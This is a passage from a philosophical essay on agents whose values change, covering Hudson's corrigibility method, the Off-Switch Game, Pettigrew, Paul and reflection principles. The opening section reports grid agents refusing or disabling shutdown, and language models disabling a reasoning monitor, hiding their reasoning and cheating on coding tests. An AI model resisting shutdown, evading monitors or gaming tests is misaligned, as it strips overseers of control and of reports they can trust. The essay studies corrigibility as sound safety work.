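If agents protect their goals because those goals concern the future, designers could try to give them goals that don't create this reason. Hudson (2026) describes a way to do this in *Corrigibility Transformation*. A corrigible goal, in Hudson's sense, gives an agent no incentive to avoid changes that people request through designated channels. The agent's best actions are the same as they would be if its goal were certain to survive those requests.

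Simple rewards and penalties don't achieve this. In one of Hudson's examples, an agent has to reach a target on a grid. The direct path crosses a tile that may trigger a request to shut down, and a button elsewhere on the grid disables the tile. Left alone, the agent takes the direct path and refuses any request. If its designers forbid refusal, it takes a detour to press the button first. If they reward it for shutting down, it goes back over the tile to trigger a request.

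Hudson's method starts by letting the agent refuse updates at no cost, so that it gains nothing by paying to block them in some other way. It then gives the agent a new goal that concerns only the present step. The reward for an action is a forecast of how well the original goal would do in the long run if the agent took that action, refused any update and went on pursuing the original goal. The agent gets this reward even if it accepts the update, and it gets a small bonus, δ, for accepting:

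Reward for action *a* while refusing updates = Q(*a*, refuse)
Reward for action *a* while accepting updates = Q(*a*, refuse) + δ

Here Q(*a*, refuse) is the forecast. Suppose the target is worth 10 points to the agent on the grid, or 8 if it first makes the detour to the button. The risk of shutdown lowers the value of the direct path to 5 if the agent accepts requests. With a bonus of 1, the scores are:

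| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept requests | 5 | 11 |
| Press the button first, refuse requests | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first, accept requests | 8 | 9 |

Under both goals, the agent does best by going directly, but it should refuse requests under the original goal and accept them under the transformed one. The transformed goal gives it no reason to seek out a request, because it gets the bonus for being willing to accept one, whether or not one arrives.

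This goal has the feature that Southan and colleagues' argument needed. The agent receives its whole reward after choosing an action and before carrying it out, so losing the goal later does not reduce that reward. For the same reason, it gains nothing by tampering with its goal or with the forecast. It can still plan ahead, because the forecast covers the long-term effects of its current actions.

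Hudson proves that the method works for any original goal that places no value on what the agent's own goals are. Until the first request arrives, the transformed agent achieves the original goal as well as the original agent would have. This assumes that an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent has. Hudson also shows that the agent will let people interrupt an action partway through. An extended version of the method penalises the agent for creating other agents that are not corrigible, but the designers must be able to identify the actions that would create them.

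The guarantee has other limits. If the agent can block updates without losing anything by it, it has no reason not to, so its designers have to ensure that every way of blocking them leaves it at least slightly worse off. The agent may also do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop, or disable a channel by accident.

Hudson tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. The models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating, and Hudson told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time with the ordinary goal of passing the tests and 1 per cent of the time with the transformed goal. Attempts to hide their reasoning fell from about 17 per cent to almost none. The new instructions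 made the models much more willing to accept shutdown but no more honest about the task, as they still tried to cheat in 92 per cent of cases.

### Letting someone else correct the agent

Hudson's agent accepts correction because its designers gave it a goal that rewards acceptance, and it need not doubt its values. An agent that doubts its values has another reason to accept correction. Hudson cites the Off-Switch Game, a 2017 model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which a machine tries to serve a person's wishes without being sure what they are. If the person tries to switch the machine off, that is evidence that it was about to do something the person doesn't want.

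Suppose the forest program's goal is to do what its owner wants, and it is considering a plan to thin the trees. It assigns a 60 per cent chance to the owner valuing the result at 10 and a 40 per cent chance to the owner valuing it at −10. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2, and dropping the plan is worth 0. If the program lets the owner decide, and the owner knows which value the result will have, the plan goes ahead only if that value is 10. The expected value is then 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the program does best to leave the decision to the owner.

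Now suppose the owner makes the wrong decision 30 per cent of the time, whether the plan is good or bad. Letting the owner decide is then worth 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.3 × (−10) = 3, which is still better than going ahead alone. If the owner is wrong more than 40 per cent of the time, the program does better to ignore the owner. The program therefore has to estimate how reliable the owner is, using only its own reasoning. It may also have information that the owner lacks, and that may be the only reason the owner orders it to stop.

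The program in this example already has the goal of doing what its owner wants and is unsure only what that is, so the owner's decision is evidence about its own goal. The paperclip machine could be certain that people would prefer fewer paperclips and still have no reason to stop making them. Hudson's method can be applied to that machine, since it does not require a good original goal, but the machine would then accept bad changes as readily as good ones. Hudson warns that someone could use an update to switch an AI from a goal that benefits society to one that serves a few private interests. The designers or their regulators would have to decide who may change the machine's goal and which changes to allow.

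Outside correction is therefore a better answer to doubts about reasoning than to doubts about values. Amelia's friend on the ground can check her fuel calculation because the friend has the same readings and plenty of oxygen, and both of them want her to reach Sitka. Someone who corrects an agent's values may reason well from bad values of their own. Parfit's young Russian asked his wife to guard against his later self and told her in advance which man to obey. That protected him from losing his ideals but gave her no way to correct them if they were mistaken.

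## Letting future or better-informed selves share in the judgment

Parfit's young Russian gave his later self no say over the land. Someone less sure of his present values might let his later self help decide. People reason this way when they sign up for a hard course because they expect to be glad of it afterwards. They can also consult an imagined, better-informed self without supposing that they will ever become that person. Either way, they bring in values they do not yet have, and they need to decide which selves to consult and how much weight to give each.

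Ullmann-Margalit called choices like Old Person's "big decisions." Such a choice changes a person's core values and is hard to undo. The person knows this when he makes it, and the life he turned down continues to matter to him.

When a change in values is brief, most people are content to side with the earlier values. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes someone who at one o'clock wants to spend five minutes on social media. He knows that once he logs on he will want to stay for thirty, and that afterwards he will wish he had stopped after five. The wish for thirty minutes is easy to dismiss as a passing temptation. But a parent's devotion to a child may last for the rest of the parent's life, so it is harder to see why the values the parent held before having the child should take priority just because they came first.

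### Valuing a life one has not lived

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people often cannot work out what their later selves would think. Her 2014 book, *Transformative Experience*, is about experiences that teach a person something they could learn only by having the experience, and that also change what they most care about. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, gives tasting durian fruit as an example of the first change. Having a first child may involve both.

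Paul thinks people usually want to make such choices by imagining what each outcome would be like for them and picking the one they would value most. But someone without children can't imagine parenthood well enough to know how much they would value it, and the experience may also change the values they would judge it by. Paul proposes choosing on the basis of what she calls revelation. People can know in advance whether they want to discover a new kind of life and who they would become in it, and they can choose for the sake of that discovery.

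McQueen (2017), in *Choosing to be changed*, considers Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is deciding whether to work in a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. She can't know what the work would be like or how it would change her. Paul would allow that she can rationally go if she values finding these things out. McQueen objects that such choices often affect other people, who may deserve a better reason than curiosity. Julia could instead ask what her existing values, roles and commitments require of her, which she can do without imagining life in Syria. This is sensible advice for Julia, but following it means judging the change by her present values, and it gives less help to someone who doubts the commitments they already have.

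Pettigrew and several other philosophers reply to Paul that people can treat ignorance of their future values like any other uncertainty. Old Person may be unable to imagine fatherhood, but he can talk to fathers who were once like him, or look at surveys. Suppose the evidence gives a 70 per cent chance that he will later score fatherhood at 12 and a 30 per cent chance that he will score it at 2. Its expected score by his later values is 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 2 = 9.

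Paul thinks that people facing a major decision also want to grasp what it would be like to live each possible future, and statistics about other parents don't provide that. But people often choose reasonably without knowing this. A patient can accept an operation because most patients recover well, even if she cannot imagine her own recovery.

Randell raises a different problem, with how the scores are measured. Decision theorists often measure how much a person values something by asking what gamble they would consider equally good. Suppose a trip round the world scores 10 and staying at home scores 0. If someone is indifferent between a guaranteed trip to Italy and an 80 per cent chance of the world trip, Italy scores 8. The method assumes that taking a risk has no value apart from its possible outcomes. Mountaineers seem to value the risk itself, and Randell argues that the same is true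 of some transformative choices, such as becoming a teacher. If so, the gambles people accept would give misleading scores for those choices. Her objection applies to one way of measuring values, and a better one might avoid it.

Even with perfect measurements, Old Person would have two sets of scores and no rule for combining them.

### Three answers that Pettigrew rejects

Pettigrew had struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child when he set out such a rule in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018). The book begins with three ways to avoid needing one.

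People's values might not really change. Pettigrew imagines that he prefers lemon sorbet to dark chocolate ice cream early in the week, but always prefers the chocolate by Friday. If a friend offers on Monday to bring him a tub on Friday, he should ask for chocolate, because he wants the pleasure of eating throughout and only its source changes. The same point explains the joke in his brother's refusal to learn to like broccoli on the grounds that he would then end up eating it, and he hated it.

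Pettigrew accepts this account for ice cream and broccoli but not for careers. In one of his examples, Aneri is choosing between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. She likes some independence, but she expects police work to make her value conformity more. The only thing she would plainly value throughout is getting whatever she prefers at the time. If she cared only about that, she would accept any change in her values, however drastic, that left her better satisfied. In another example, Chinara longs to have written a novel but will stop caring about it as soon as she finishes. She would never have what she wants while she wants it, yet it seems reasonable for her to write the book.

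Another approach, close to Ullmann-Margalit's own, is to ask which values one would prefer to have. Giang cares only for serious things, but he would like to care a little more for frivolity, as his friend Gail does. That gives him a reason to spend time with her. The approach helps less when someone is content to prefer a childless life now but would be equally content, as a parent, to prefer parenthood. Pettigrew also sees no reason why a preference about preferences should always take priority. Giang could remove the conflict by giving up his wish to be more like Gail. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a review of the book, Strohmaier (2021) suggests that readers may want a fuller treatment of this approach than Pettigrew's short chapter.

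Finally, someone who believes in objective values can treat a change of values as a change of opinion about what is worthwhile. New parents talk this way when they say that holding their baby taught them the importance of family. The problem is then how to weigh present opinions against expected later ones, which is the subject of reflection principles. Pettigrew rejects this solution because it requires a single correct set of values that settles even how much a life in music is worth compared with a life in physics, which he finds implausible.

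### Adding up the selves' utilities

Pettigrew's own proposal is that a person should choose as if on behalf of a group made up of their past, present and future selves. Each self has a utility function. The present self gives each function a weight between 0 and 1, with all the weights adding up to 1, and scores an outcome like this:

Utility for the decision = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

Here Uᵢ is the utility that self *i* gives the outcome and αᵢ is that self's weight. The person then calculates expected utilities from these scores in the usual way.

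The probabilities come from the present self alone. Pettigrew's reason is that everyone in a group wants accurate beliefs, so nobody can complain if the decision-maker uses the best-informed opinion available, though they could complain if he considered only his own wishes.

Suppose Old Person scores staying childless at 10 and having a child at 4, while New Person would score them at 2 and 12. If Old Person's weight is *w* and New Person's is 1 − *w*, the totals are:

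Stay childless: 10*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 8*w*
Have a child: 4*w* + 12(1 − *w*) = 12 − 8*w*

These are equal when *w* is 0.625. He should stay childless if the weight on his present values is higher than that, and have the child if it is lower.

This calculation uses New Person's scores for both lives, but New Person will never exist if Old Person stays childless. Pettigrew's rule counts only the selves who would exist if the person chose the option being scored. A man who stays childless and keeps his values will score his life at 10 both now and later, so childlessness gets 10 whatever the weights. Fatherhood still gets 12 − 8*w*, which is higher than 10 only if *w* is below 0.25.

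| Weight on present values | Stay childless, if New Person also scores it | Stay childless, by Pettigrew's rule | Have a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7.6 | 10 | 6.4 |
| 0.625 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 10 | 10.4 |

A man who gave equal weight to his present and later values would have a child by the first method and stay childless by Pettigrew's. The choice of method therefore matters as much as the choice of weights. In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) supports Pettigrew's side. He considers someone who would prefer to be single if married, and married if single. He concludes that how a person would have felt about a life if they had not led it is irrelevant to what they should prudently do.

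In a simpler example from Pettigrew, a cafeteria offers two menus, each beginning with a pill. The first menu's pill makes the diner love both lemon sorbet and chocolate ice cream, but chocolate more, and the menu then serves lemon sorbet. The second menu's pill makes the diner hate both, but chocolate slightly less, and the menu then serves chocolate. After either pill the diner would prefer chocolate, but the first menu is clearly better because the diner will love the dessert it serves.

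The example also shows what is wrong with choosing something because one will be glad of it. New Person will be glad he had a child, since his values score fatherhood at 12 and childlessness at 2. But if Old Person stays childless, he will never hold those values and will go on scoring childlessness at 10. On Pettigrew's view, he should compare New Person's 12 with that 10, and also count his present dislike of the idea of having a child.

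In some cases the later self will exist whatever the person chooses. The young Russian expected to lose his ideals whether or not he signed the document, so his older self could score both outcomes. With Old Person's numbers, the verdict would change at 0.625 even under Pettigrew's rule. An agent therefore has to know whether its choice will change its values or only determine the outcome its changed self will face.

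All of these sums assume that 12 points for New Person means more than 10 points for Old Person. But doubling every number in a utility function doesn't change the preferences it represents. If New Person's scores were 4 and 24 instead of 2 and 12, the verdict would change at about 0.77 in the version where he scores both lives. One remedy is to give each self's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1. With only these two options, the verdict would then change at exactly 0.5. Pettigrew discusses this and several other ways of putting the selves on one scale, and the choice among them can change the result.

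Averaging can also lead to a choice that every member of a group opposes. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which is either a biography of the president or a political drama set in the city. Staying at home scores 0 for both. Maura would score the biography at 3 and the drama at −5, and is 75 per cent sure that it is the biography. Noni has the opposite tastes and is 75 per cent sure that it is the drama. Each therefore gives going out an expected score of 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1. But their scores average −1 whichever kind of film it is, so by that standard they should stay at home.

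Pettigrew thinks the friends' agreement is superficial, because each is hoping for a film the other would hate. He accepts, though, that his own rule can also rely on superficial agreement. Every self may favour an option described only as "adopting Sophie", but the result may reverse if the description distinguishes a shy Sophie from an outgoing one. He argues that he can solve this problem.

### Who sets the weights

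Pettigrew finds almost no rule of rationality that fixes how much weight people should give their past and future selves. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he suggests that people have something like a moral duty to give some weight to future selves, whom their decisions affect, and to past selves who made sacrifices for them. This leaves a wide range of permissible weights.

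To choose within that range, Pettigrew draws on Parfit's idea that people have more reason to care about selves to whom they are more strongly connected psychologically. Those connections may be shared memories and beliefs, or shared values. The present self may also owe something to a past self. Blandine, for example, wanted for years to play in a band but has recently come to prefer particle physics. If she now benefits from something her earlier self gave up, he thinks the old ambition may still deserve some weight.

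It isn't always clear which wishes belong to which self. Bill has been an atheist all his life and has taken pride in facing death without religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. His values may have changed, in which case only his past selves object to the visit. Pettigrew thinks it more likely that Bill still has his old values and is tempted to act against them. Anyone assigning the weights would first have to decide which description is true.

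In *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) argues that a rule with such loose weights gives little practical guidance. Pettigrew's character Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to sign now, but knows that in retirement he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew would have him sign, because his retired self's values are so far from his present ones. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer the charity later. By the same argument, she should choose the portraits.

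Burri thinks it would be reasonable for Fernanda to give more weight to her later values because they are morally better. Pettigrew's formula allows this, since she can set the weights as she likes. But to set them this way, she must already know which values are better, and then she would hardly need the formula. Burri still recommends Pettigrew's book and doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

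The philosopher Arif Ahmed has raised a different objection, which applies to both Parfit's idea and Pettigrew's rule. If people care most about the selves closest to them, their priorities will shift over time, and other people can take advantage of that. Suppose a friend has spare tickets for two musicals and offers someone *In the Heights* for free or *Hamilton* for a small payment. In the morning she pays for *Hamilton*. By the afternoon her preference has changed, and she pays again to swap it for the ticket she could have had for free.

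Pettigrew replies that this shows only that her changing preferences would serve her badly in one unusual situation. She has no reason to expect those two offers in that order, and no other set of preferences would do better in every situation. This seems right for theatre tickets, but it is less reassuring when someone else knows how a person's values will change and can choose which offers to make, as a recruiter or a lender sometimes can.

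### Values that are easy to satisfy

If later selves have a say, a person might get a better result just by becoming easier to please. Pettigrew calls this the Stoic objection. Suppose someone living under an oppressive government gives equal weight to one past, one present and one future self. If he campaigns for reform, all three will score the result at 5. If he trains himself to approve of the oppression, his past and present selves will score the result at 2, but his future self might score it at 12. The average is 5 for reform and about 5.3 for learning to approve of the oppression, so by this method he should give up the campaign.

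Pettigrew finds this intolerable. He proposes giving a later self less weight the more its values differ from the present ones, counting only the values that bear on the decision. In one version of Aneri's case, she and all her later selves would score the conservation job at 6. She scores police work at 2 now, but would score it at 18 after some years in the force. She should join the police only if her later self gets a weight of more than 0.25. Pettigrew concludes that she would join only if she discounted that self very little. He adds that someone choosing a career early in life has many later selves to count, so in a more realistic model she might join even with a larger discount.

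He also hopes that this prevents a later self from deciding the outcome just by having very strong preferences, since its weight falls as its scores rise. This works only if the weight falls fast enough. Suppose Aneri gives the later police officer a weight of 0.2. Police work then scores 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 18 = 5.2, and she chooses conservation. If the officer instead scored the job at 34, and Aneri cut the weight only to 0.15, police work would score 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 34 = 6.8, and she would join the police.

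The remedy also protects whatever values a person starts with. A cruel man who followed it would give little weight to the kind man he might become, for the same reason that a reformer would give little weight to the collaborator. At one extreme, the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues gives its later values no weight. At the other, their hedonistic agent will adopt a goal that any outcome satisfies. Pettigrew's rule allows every position between them, but the agent has to pick one using its current values.

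### Growing into a value

Paul and Pettigrew mostly consider people who stop, look at their options and choose. Agnes Callard's 2018 book *Aspiration* is about people who acquire a value gradually by working at it. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. She may need small rewards to keep listening. She has some idea that the music is worth loving, but she knows this idea is poor compared with the understanding she hopes to gain.

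Callard says that the student acts on a proleptic reason, one that a person can grasp only in part until she has the value it points to. The student doesn't yet have the full reason that a music lover has. Wanting better marks or more cultivated friends may help her along, but it isn't her whole reason, because she would think something had gone wrong if she found she was listening to music only for the marks.

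*Aspiration*, a review of the book in The Philosophers' Magazine, contrasts this with the work of Ullmann-Margalit and Paul, who in the reviewer's opinion still separate a person's reasoning from the action it eventually leads to. The two are hard to separate in the student's case. She listens to a string quartet, loses track of the music, asks the teacher what she missed and listens again. Each attempt is part of her effort to become a music lover and also gives her a slightly better idea of whether becoming one is worthwhile.

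This adds something important to a theory of single choices. The student doesn't have to decide at the start how much weight a music lover's opinion deserves, and she can drop the class if the music still bores her after a year. Parents also often grow into parenthood gradually, through years of wanting a child and caring for other people's children. Old Person fits this pattern less well, because he dreaded what he would become and was not working towards it.

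Her gradual progress does not guarantee that she is moving towards something good. A recruit to a violent gang may admire its older members, sense that they understand something about loyalty that he doesn't, and work hard to see the world as they do. He too could stop at any stage, but the self who decides whether to stop will already be partly a gang member. Callard's account explains how someone can reasonably pursue a value they do not yet understand, but the student and the recruit still need a way to tell whether they are gaining insight or only getting used to the people around them.

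### What a better-informed self would want

One can also ask what one would want with better information and more time to think, instead of waiting for a later self. Philosophers call the result idealised values. Peter Railton argued in the 1980s that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for milk, but doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

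An adviser of this kind has an advantage over New Person. It advises the person as he is and doesn't have to live the life it recommends, so it has no reason to prefer a life merely because that life would easily satisfy it. Its verdict also doesn't depend on which option the actual person later chooses.

But Lonnie's case is easy, because he already wants to feel better and is only mistaken about how. Information can correct a derived preference without changing the desire behind it. Full information would help Bostrom's sand-counting machine count more accurately, but it need not lead the machine to do anything else. An ideal adviser can change a person's fundamental values only if its knowledge changes how it feels about things as well as what it believes about them.

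Paul's problem also applies here. A fully informed adviser would have to know what it is like to live each of the lives it compares. David Sobel argued in the 1990s that living one life can spoil a person's ability to appreciate another. Someone who has spent years in a modern city may be unable to experience an isolated religious community as its lifelong members do. The adviser could forget each life before starting the next, but it would have to remember all the lives to compare them, and it would then be unlike any of the people who had lived them.

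Other philosophers rely on a method of reasoning instead of an adviser. In what John Rawls named reflective equilibrium, a person compares general principles with judgments about particular cases and revises either when they conflict. For example, someone may believe both that one should always maximise total happiness and that it is wrong to frame an innocent man to prevent a riot. They can give up the principle, qualify it or change their mind about the case. They continue until their principles and judgments fit together. This lets people use particular judgments to correct bad principles, but they can reach consistency in more than one way, and Rawls did not assume that everyone would reach the same conclusions.

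Yudkowsky made a similar proposal for AI in 2004. He suggested that a very capable AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had matured further in one another's company. He illustrated the basic idea with a man who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. A helpful machine would give him box B. "Coherent" means that the machine should act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree.

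### When the order of reflection matters

In his 2021 essay *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith asks which process of idealisation should count. One could give people every relevant fact, have them live through many lives, let them argue with one another for a thousand years, or make them cleverer, calmer or kinder. Carlsmith sees no reason to expect all of these to lead to the same values, and no fact that marks one of them as right.

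Even a single process can give different results if its steps come in a different order. Suppose someone is deciding how much loyalty to friends should matter compared with the good of everyone. Let her weight for loyalty be a number between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5. A powerful argument for impartiality would halve whatever weight she has when she hears it. An equally powerful argument for loyalty would take her half of the remaining way to 1. She hears each of them once:

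Impartiality, then loyalty: 0.5 → 0.25 → 0.625
Loyalty, then impartiality: 0.5 → 0.75 → 0.375

If she will help a friend before a stranger only when the weight is above 0.5, the order in which she hears the arguments determines what she does, even though she hears the same arguments and considers them just as carefully in both cases.

Thinking for longer would not help her either. If she keeps going back and forth between the two arguments, her weight eventually alternates between about 0.67 just after she considers loyalty and about 0.33 just after she considers impartiality, so what she ends up valuing depends on when she stops.

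She could use a method that ignores the order of the arguments, such as averaging over all of them. But that is one more idealising process, and some people would have good reason to reject it. They might say that a later argument sometimes exposes a mistake in an earlier one, and an average would still give weight to the mistake. She could choose between the methods by her present values, but then the result would still depend on those values. She can't ask what her idealised self would choose without having already picked a method.

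The most modest reply is to act on idealised values only where the reasonable methods agree. If she would help the friend whenever she gives loyalty a weight above 0.2, she should help no matter which argument she heard last. All the methods would also give Lonnie his clear fluids and the other man his diamond. Yudkowsky's restriction to wishes that cohere has the same purpose. This approach leaves open the questions that divide the methods, and people may disagree about which methods are reasonable, but it could settle many decisions.

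Another reply is to limit how far idealisation may go. Yudkowsky considered how hard it would be to explain a person's extrapolated wishes to the person as they are now. The person would accept some wishes at once, accept others only after long education, and find others incomprehensible. A cautious agent could accept only changes that it would approve of after a short explanation. But a series of changes that each pass this test can still add up to one that the agent would have rejected at the start. The young Russian might have approved of each small compromise on the way to middle age, and he would still have been horrified by the landowner he became.

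Carlsmith suggests that reflection may involve more than discovering values that are already there. When idealised selves disagree, a person may have to decide what to stand for, considering their advice without treating any of them as the final authority. This seems the most honest account of the woman torn between her friends and everyone else. She can still discover that she misremembered a promise or misunderstood an argument, and those discoveries should change her mind whatever order they come in.

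## Telling learning about value from merely being changed

A woman who learns that she misremembered a promise may want something different because of that fact. Some changes in fundamental values might be discoveries too. An agent can be unsure what is valuable, just as it can be unsure about tomorrow's weather, and treat arguments and experiences as evidence. It could then welcome the changes that come from learning and resist the rest.

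Suppose a forester, Ines, is unsure whether plants matter for their own sake. Her credence that they do, or her confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.5. She could study the question for a year, which she expects to leave her at either 0.9 or 0.1, with both equally likely. Or she could take a pill that is certain to leave her at 0.9. Both options could bring her to 0.9, but taking the pill doesn't look like a way of finding out whether plants matter.

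### What to expect of one's later opinions

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a reflection principle, a rule that ties present opinions to the opinions one expects to hold later. Roush writes it like this:

P₀(q | P₁(q) = x) = x

P₀ is a person's present credence, P₁ is her credence at some later time, and the bar means "given that". On the supposition that she will later be 0.9 confident that plants matter, Ines should be 0.9 confident of it now. It follows that her present credence should equal the average of the credences she might have later, each weighted by its probability:

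Study: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5
Pill: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

Only the study's average matches her present credence of 0.5. If she thought the pill would give her insight, she should already be 0.9 confident. The same goes for new parents who say that their baby taught them the importance of family. If Old Person is sure that fatherhood would teach him this, he should believe it before he has a child.

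A matching average is not enough. Suppose another pill would leave Ines at 0.9 or 0.1 at random, with equal probability. Her expected credence is again 0.5. But if she were told in advance that the pill would leave her at 0.9, she would learn only the outcome of a random process and nothing about plants. Her credence on that supposition should therefore stay at 0.5, whereas van Fraassen's principle requires 0.9. To satisfy the principle in the case of the study, Ines must think that if a year's study would convince her that plants matter, they very probably do. She can't infer this from the averages; she needs a view about how reliably her studying would lead her to the truth.

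### Drugs, forgetting and foreseen bias

The principle has well-known exceptions. Van Fraassen (1995) noted that his critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would impair his judgment. Someone who knows that a drug will convince him he can fly should not start believing it now. A woman should not doubt what she ate this morning because she will have forgotten it in a year. A father judging his daughter's music competition may expect to be sure afterward that she played best. If he knows that he overrates his children, he should discount that verdict in advance.

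One can save the principle by restricting it. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, describes it as a principle about learning, or about favourable changes of opinion in general. The restricted principle no longer covers drugs and forgetting, but Ines can't use it to find out whether a change is a case of learning, because she has to decide that before she applies it. Skyrms acknowledges this in *The Value of Knowledge*, where he uses a version of the principle to express an agent's belief that a coming change of opinion is legitimate.

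The principle can still reveal an inconsistency. If Ines calls the first pill a lesson but keeps her credence at 0.5, she has made a mistake by her own standards. But she could remove the inconsistency by raising her credence to 0.9 at once, as a convert might, and she would then satisfy the principle.

People can often check which changes to their beliefs about the world to trust. They can give the drug to volunteers and count their errors in arithmetic. It is harder to check whether the recruit who admired his gang's older members has learned something about value after two years or has merely been changed. The members say he has learned what loyalty means, and his sister says the gang has blunted his conscience. They may agree about everything he saw and did there, but they disagree about whether he learned because they disagree about loyalty. This again raises the question of which standard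 to use.

### What free information is worth

If Ines regards her year of study as learning, she also has a reason to want it. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding, and expects to do better if the evidence might change the decision. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the argument in the 1920s without publishing it, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner in a paper Hosiasson published in 1931.

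The proof compares two quantities. EU(A | e) is the expected utility of act A given the result e:

Decide now: the highest value, over all acts A, of Σ P(e) × EU(A | e)
Look first: Σ P(e) × the highest value, over all acts A, of EU(A | e)

Someone who decides now has to pick a single act to cover every possible result. Looking first lets them pick the best act for each result, and they could still pick the same act whatever they see, so looking can't lower the expected value of their choice.

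Suppose Ines has to decide whether to fell a stand of old trees. Felling scores −10 if plants matter and 6 if they don't, while leaving the trees scores 0. Her credence that plants matter is now 0.5, so felling is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 6 = −2, and she would leave them. If the study raises her credence to 0.9, she will still leave them. If it lowers her credence to 0.1, felling will be worth 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4, and she will fell them. The two results are equally likely, so the study is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4.4 = 2.2.

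The pill that works by chance would lead to the same later credences and behaviour. But if it lowered her credence that plants matter to 0.1, the chance that they matter would still be 0.5 as far as she can tell now, so felling the trees would have an expected value of −2.

| Option | Possible later credences | Expected score now |
|---|---|---|
| Decide now | 0.5 | 0 |
| Study first | 0.9 or 0.1 | 2.2 |
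| Pill with a certain effect | 0.9 | 0 |
| Pill that works by chance | 0.9 or 0.1 | −1 |

These calculations assume that Ines can measure how wrong it is to fell a tree and how much its timber is worth on the same scale, which is as hard as putting the values of Pettigrew's changing selves on one scale.

Skyrms sets out the conditions under which Good's theorem holds. The observation must be free, and it must not spoil the thing observed, as lighting a match to check that it is dry would. The agent must also expect to respond properly to what it sees. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of every experimental result. That prisoner may be better off with no experiment, and so may a compulsive loser, who believes the result and then picks the worst act.

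The theorem's last condition, that the agent will later choose by the utilities it has now, matters most for an agent whose values may change. If a year in the forest changed what Ines ultimately cared about, as well as what she believed about plants, she might then choose by different utilities, and the theorem would not determine whether she should go.

The theorem also fails for evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good the world probably is given that one performs it, whether or not the act makes it so. Suppose an open box holds $1,000, and a psychologist has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she predicted that you would take the closed box alone. She offers to let you look inside it before you choose. Skyrms expects an evidential decision theorist to refuse, because he would take both boxes whatever he saw, and taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty.

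However, the agent doesn't have to be able to say what it will learn. Skyrms shows that the result holds even when the agent expects only to sit and think, hoping for a flash of insight, provided it regards the change as learning in van Fraassen's sense. This suits moral reflection, which seldom produces a result that could be recorded like an experimental observation.

### Foreseeing what one will want

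Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, proposes a parallel rule for desires. A rational person, he suggests, should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. If Des₁(X) is how desirable she finds X now and Des₂(X) is how desirable she will find it later, then:

Des₁(X) = the expected value of Des₂(X)

Arntzenius gives the example of a man who gets orange juice every morning from a stand outside his door. Today he would pay 10 cents to have coffee instead in two days' time, and he knows that tomorrow he will be willing to pay 10 cents to switch back to juice. If he acts on both desires, he will pay 20 cents and get the juice he would have had anyway. He might see this coming and refuse to pay the first 10 cents, but Arntzenius still finds the foreseeable switch worrying. The rule does allow tastes to change. Someone can like bananas today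 and know that she will like oranges tomorrow, so long as she already wants an orange for tomorrow's lunch.

Parfit's young Russian breaks this rule, because he foresees that he will care less about the peasants in middle age. To comply, he would have to care less about them now for that reason, which seems a poor one.

Arntzenius needs only a weaker rule, that new evidence alone should never produce a foreseeable switch like this. He asks you to imagine a friend who starts with your beliefs and utilities, learns something more, and may tell you what to do but not why. You should surely take the advice. A future self who differs from you only in being better informed is in the same position as that friend. *Desire Reflection*, a blog post, sketches a proof that the rule for beliefs implies the rule for desires, if one sets aside head injuries and similar mishaps.

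The older Russian differs from the friend because he doesn't share the young man's utilities. The young man would have to take the older man's advice only if he thought growing older would teach him something about what the peasants are owed, which would be a change in his beliefs about value.

### Whether a desire can be a belief about what is good

For this to work, beliefs about value have to guide desires. The simplest idea is that a rational agent wants a thing exactly as much as it believes the thing to be good. David Lewis argued in *Desire as Belief* (1988) that this is impossible. He was defending a view he traced to David Hume, that "we are moved entirely by desire" and no belief about goodness requires a matching desire.

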